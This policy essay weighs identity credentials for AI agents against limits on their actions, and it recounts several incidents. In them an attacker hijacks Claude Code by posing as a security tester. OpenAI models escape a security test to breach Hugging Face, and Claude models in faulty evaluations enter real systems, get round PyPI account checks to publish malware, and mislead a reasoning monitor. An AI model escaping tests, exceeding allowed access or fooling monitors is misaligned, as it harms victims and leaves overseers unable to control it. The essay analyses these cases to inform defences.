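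Deterrence depends on what happens after tracing. In a simple model, the fraud is worth attempting only if the gain exceeds the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of being traced × chance of punishment once traced × penalty

In an illustrative case, a fraud gains €1,000 and the penalty is €20,000. If the railway traces 10% of fraudsters and the courts punish 40% of those, the expected penalty is €800, so the fraud is still profitable. If credentials raise tracing to 50%, the expected penalty rises to €4,000 and the fraud is no longer profitable. But if the fraudster lives in a country that punishes only 2% of those traced, the expected penalty is just €200 even with 50% tracing. Credentials therefore deter people whom somebody can punish. South Korea's commenters could be punished, but state-backed hackers usually cannot.

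### Espionage through customer accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In the ten days after detecting the group, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

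The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. An identity check could have tested the claim about their employers, but a state intelligence service could probably have passed it by using a front company or a real employee's account. Anthropic's report does not explain how the group opened its accounts, so it is hard to tell how much difference a stricter check would have made.

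The group's behaviour eventually exposed it. The attack was sustained and peaked at several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic could then ban the group's accounts, and a limit of one account per person would have made them harder to replace. That would have helped stop the group but done little for the other tasks. The report mentions no arrests or compensation for victims, and knowing a name would not have made either much more likely.

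### Laboratories' own models in real systems

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company went to the police without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its own models had done it after escaping from a security test. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion.

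An identifier might have helped more in this incident than in any of the others here. OpenAI had no reason to hide, and with one, Hugging Face could have phoned OpenAI on the first day. Instead, Hugging Face took two days to end the attack after detecting it.

But the identifier would have had to stay attached to the agent's requests after it escaped. The software developer Simon Willison explains that the agent gained full control of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) at another company, Modal, and ran its campaign from there. With Web Bot Auth, the operator's systems usually add the signature. An agent that has left those systems sends unsigned requests, or perhaps requests signed by whoever owns the machine it has taken over. Hugging Face might have found no signature, or one that led to an innocent Modal customer.

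There had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's technical report records that its agents had used an internal software store to communicate with one another in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. OpenAI could work out whose agents were on its own network without a credential, but it needed to notice what they were doing and contain them.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic could at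 first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A signature in the victims' logs would have helped only if somebody had read them. Searching the operator's own records was far more effective, so a duty to search them promptly would probably have shortened the delay more than a credential would have.

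One of these cases also tested whether scarce accounts keep attackers out. A model tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. It needed an email address to open an account, and it first looked for a phone number so that it could get an email address. It could not find a free number or raise the money for one. This held it up only until it found a free email provider that did not require a phone number and that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's automated security checks removed the package after about an hour without needing the uploader's identity, but fifteen real systems had already run it.

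Knowing the operator makes redress possible, but someone still has to pursue it. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. The law may not require much disclosure either. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress two days after OpenAI came forward. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They would have to report a short list of grave events, but only those that happened outside structured testing. As introduced, the bill would not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report any of these incidents.

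Public bodies can cause such accidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and the institute reported the incident itself.

### A hijacked tool and a self-hosted model

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the theft.

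A hijacked internal tool can pass an identity check with a genuine identity. It is the right tool, running at the right company with properly approved access, but the wrong person is giving it instructions. Tracing the misuse to North Korea identifies who is responsible in one sense, but it gives Binance nobody it can realistically sue.

The influence network CopyCop did not need an account with an AI company, so no such company could check its operator's identity or cut off his access. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in September 2025 that CopyCop was running its own altered copies of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and had used them to fill fake news sites with articles. Recorded Future attributed the network to an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence.

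Researchers traced him anyway, through his websites and their infrastructure, and the European Union imposed sanctions on him in December 2025. Journalists had already named him in 2024, but this did not stop him, and Recorded Future counted at least 200 new sites between March and September 2025. Each site could have published a key and signed its traffic, because a fake newspaper can control its domain as securely as a real one.

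| Incident | What responders achieved | What a credential would probably have shown | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude accounts | Traced it to a state-backed group and banned accounts | A customer, perhaps with a borrowed or invented employer | Banned accounts would have been harder to replace |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the attack; OpenAI identified itself later | OpenAI, or else nothing or the owner of the hijacked sandbox | Hugging Face could have called OpenAI days earlier, if the identifier had survived the escape |
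| Claude models in misconfigured tests | Anthropic found the cases and told the victims | Anthropic or its testing partner | Little, since the victims it first reached had noticed nothing |
| Binance theft | The FBI attributed it to North Korea | Binance's own tool, correctly identified | Little, because the tool's identity was genuine |
| CopyCop | Researchers traced it and the EU imposed sanctions | A valid owner for each new domain | Little, because domains are cheap and there was no AI account to close |

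Hugging Face was the only case in which the lack of an identity was clearly a major obstacle. However, these cases are unusual because they involve governments, leading laboratories and one very large theft, while ordinary fraud seldom gets a public investigation. A credential might do much more against someone who defrauds the railway from a flat in Lyon, with no front company and within reach of the police.

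### How a valid credential reaches the wrong hands

Theft is the most obvious way. The PyPI package collected a security company's credentials, and the model then used them to get further into that company's systems. Many organisations make such thefts hard to trace. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, secret strings that give access to a service, while only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. If 12 agents share a key and a thief copies it, the log cannot show which agent leaked it. Cancelling the key locks out the thief, but it also cuts off every agent that uses the key.

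An attacker can hijack an agent without taking the key from its owner. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that make Ana's assistant buy a €300 ticket for a stranger. Acme's signature and Ana's login would both be valid, so the records would lead to Ana, even though she is the victim. Her €60 limit would stop the purchase if the railway enforced it.

Actions are harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues argue that each handover should narrow what the next agent may do, but no deployed standard lets a site check this across several handovers.

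A fraudster can use a shell company to get credentials without stealing anything. He registers the company, hires someone to act as its director and truthfully proves that the company runs his agent. After the fraud, he abandons the company. Similarly, a swindler can rent a phone number and make fully attested calls. Public records of companies' real owners would help, but governments do not always keep them. A 2021 American law required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

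Renting out personhood credentials undermines them even when the identity check works perfectly. Ohlhaver and colleagues (2024) studied Idena, a network whose members all solve puzzles at the same time so that nobody can take the test twice. Members rented their keys to people whom Porcelli calls "puppeteers". The network could count people correctly while a few puppeteers controlled many accounts.

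If a tout makes €20 on each cheap ticket and every credential allows two, he can pay up to €40 to rent a credential without losing money. Someone who never takes the train might accept €5. When the railway bans the credential, the tout rents another, but the person who rented it out can no longer use it. Poorer people are more likely to take such an offer, so a measure against touts can become another source of exclusion.

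Mehta (2026) studied a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks, and found advertised jobs that involved impersonation and getting past authentication. Checking that a user is a real person can't prevent this, because the agent has paid a real person to pass the check. A limit on tokens, as in Porcelli's scheme, would at least restrict how much each person can sell.

### Whom AI companies check, and whom they turn away

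AI companies can check customers before an agent reaches a website. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that want to use some of its advanced models through its API. Someone in the organisation has to show a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

That limit slows abusers down but does not keep them to one account. One document could verify up to five organisations in a year, on days 0, 90, 180, 270 and 360. Someone who rented 20 people's documents could verify up to 100. Even so, replacing a banned account would take money and planning, which might discourage a small fraudster.

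Anthropic also restricts access by ownership. In September 2025 it barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The rule stops a Chinese parent from getting access just by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, but it also excludes a subsidiary that only wants to translate product manuals.

These checks shut out people without identity documents, as other document checks do, and people in unsupported countries even if they have valid passports. Others will not want to give an AI company a copy of their documents. They can often download an open model instead, if they have the skill and a powerful enough computer. Criminals can do the same, as CopyCop shows. The checks therefore restrict misuse most when the company's model is much better than the free alternatives, which is also when losing access harms legitimate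 users most.

AI companies could test whether identity verification is worthwhile by comparing rates of serious misuse among verified and unverified customers of the same model. They would have to choose at random which new customers to verify, because people planning misuse are unlikely to volunteer.

### What identity could do at its best

Chan and colleagues' argument for giving each AI system an identifier is strongest for accidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion. To work after an agent escapes, the identifier could not come only from the agent's original operator. Cloud companies could, for example, record which customer started each program and answer urgent requests from victims. This would make incidents traceable without revealing the customer's name to every website, but if someone hijacked an account, the record would still name the wrong customer.

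Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go much further in *How to Count AIs*. They begin with a scenario in which a household asks an AI agent to improve its internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because something in the swarm has used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

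Arbel and colleagues call the link from an agent's action to a responsible human "thin" identity. They point out that even honest users have a reason to keep this link weak, since they might be liable for an accident, so a voluntary scheme would miss many of them. Even when thin identity works, it is not enough, because the human may be abroad, insolvent or hard to find, or may have taken reasonable care over an agent whose actions nobody could predict. The law also needs "thick" identity, which distinguishes lasting AI agents with coherent goals so that the law can penalise them directly.

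Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its corporate acts must carry a digital certificate, and the AI in charge can give other agents narrower permissions. If an A-corp cheated the railway, the railway could claim against the A-corp's own money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems in charge to avoid such losses because the systems need those resources to pursue their goals.

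This offers better redress than a bare name because it puts assets behind the agent. But an A-corp with €100 in its account would be just another shell company. Lawmakers could require a deposit or insurance, but that would keep out hobbyists, much as a registration fee would. An agent needs the certificate to sign a contract or spend the A-corp's money, but not to break into a computer, so an escaped agent could do harm without leaving the trail the scheme relies on.

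The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make A-corps compulsory for access to things most agents need, such as American markets and computing power. That might work for a commercial shopping agent, but it would not affect a model running on its owner's computer in Moscow.

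Cloudflare makes a more modest claim, that identification lets a site act against one user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent, so here it reduces exclusion. According to Rijo, Cloudflare reasons that sites could once block intermediaries and ask people to visit directly, but will lose that option if most traffic comes through agents.

The Hashed User ID already allows this for some logged-in users, but the railway still has to pay for a disputed order. To recover the cost, it would need either an agreement with Acme about who pays when an agent misbehaves or a court willing to decide who pays.

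### Limits that apply whoever is asking

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the web's new identity layer will establish who is making a request but not whether a site should allow it. Cloudflare partly agrees. It thinks sites should ask, among other things, whether traffic is part of an attack and whether a crawler's load is proportionate to the visitors it sends back, and a site can answer both questions without knowing the sender's name.

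*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) bases its advice to public services and businesses on a similar idea. When an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service should check that evidence and keep a record. For important actions, the service should also set a spending cap, ask the user again, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. These safeguards still apply when the agent shows no credential or an attacker has hijacked it. Loosemore also advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls an account, not as proof that a person took the action.

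To limit refund fraud, the railway could compare each claim with the train's actual arrival time, pay refunds only to the card that bought the ticket, and hold large payments for a few days. A cap of €50 a month per account would also help, but it depends on identity, because a fraudster with 20 accounts could still collect €1,000. Opening more accounts would not get around a limit on each payment or on total daily refunds, though a daily total could make honest customers wait for their money after a day with many late trains.

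Loosemore's scheme also has an exclusion problem. Its diagram for agents that declare themselves includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but he expects many other agents to use a customer's ordinary login, where a service can't tell them from the customer. A hobbyist's agent that identified itself as software but had no signature would be refused, while one that didn't identify itself might get in. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how strong the temptation not to identify an agent can be.

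Limits on actions cannot reverse every harm, either. A bank can return a payment, but Hugging Face cannot take back data that an intruder has already seen. Limits also don't help much when every request is legitimate. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. A cap on objections would deny some residents a right to object, and identity checks would only confirm that they live there. The municipality probably needs faster ways to handle objections, or more accurate valuations.

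Automatic checks on behaviour can also fail. Anthropic tested monitors on its own incidents, and those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case, because the model had written that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated that statement as true. A site that relies on behaviour should therefore judge an agent more by its actions than by its explanation.

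Combining the two approaches would let sites ask for credentials much less often. The railway could let anyone look up trains, buy a ticket and claim a small refund that its own records support. It could require a credential only for instant refunds above €50. People without one could still travel, but would wait a few days for a manual check before receiving a refund that large.
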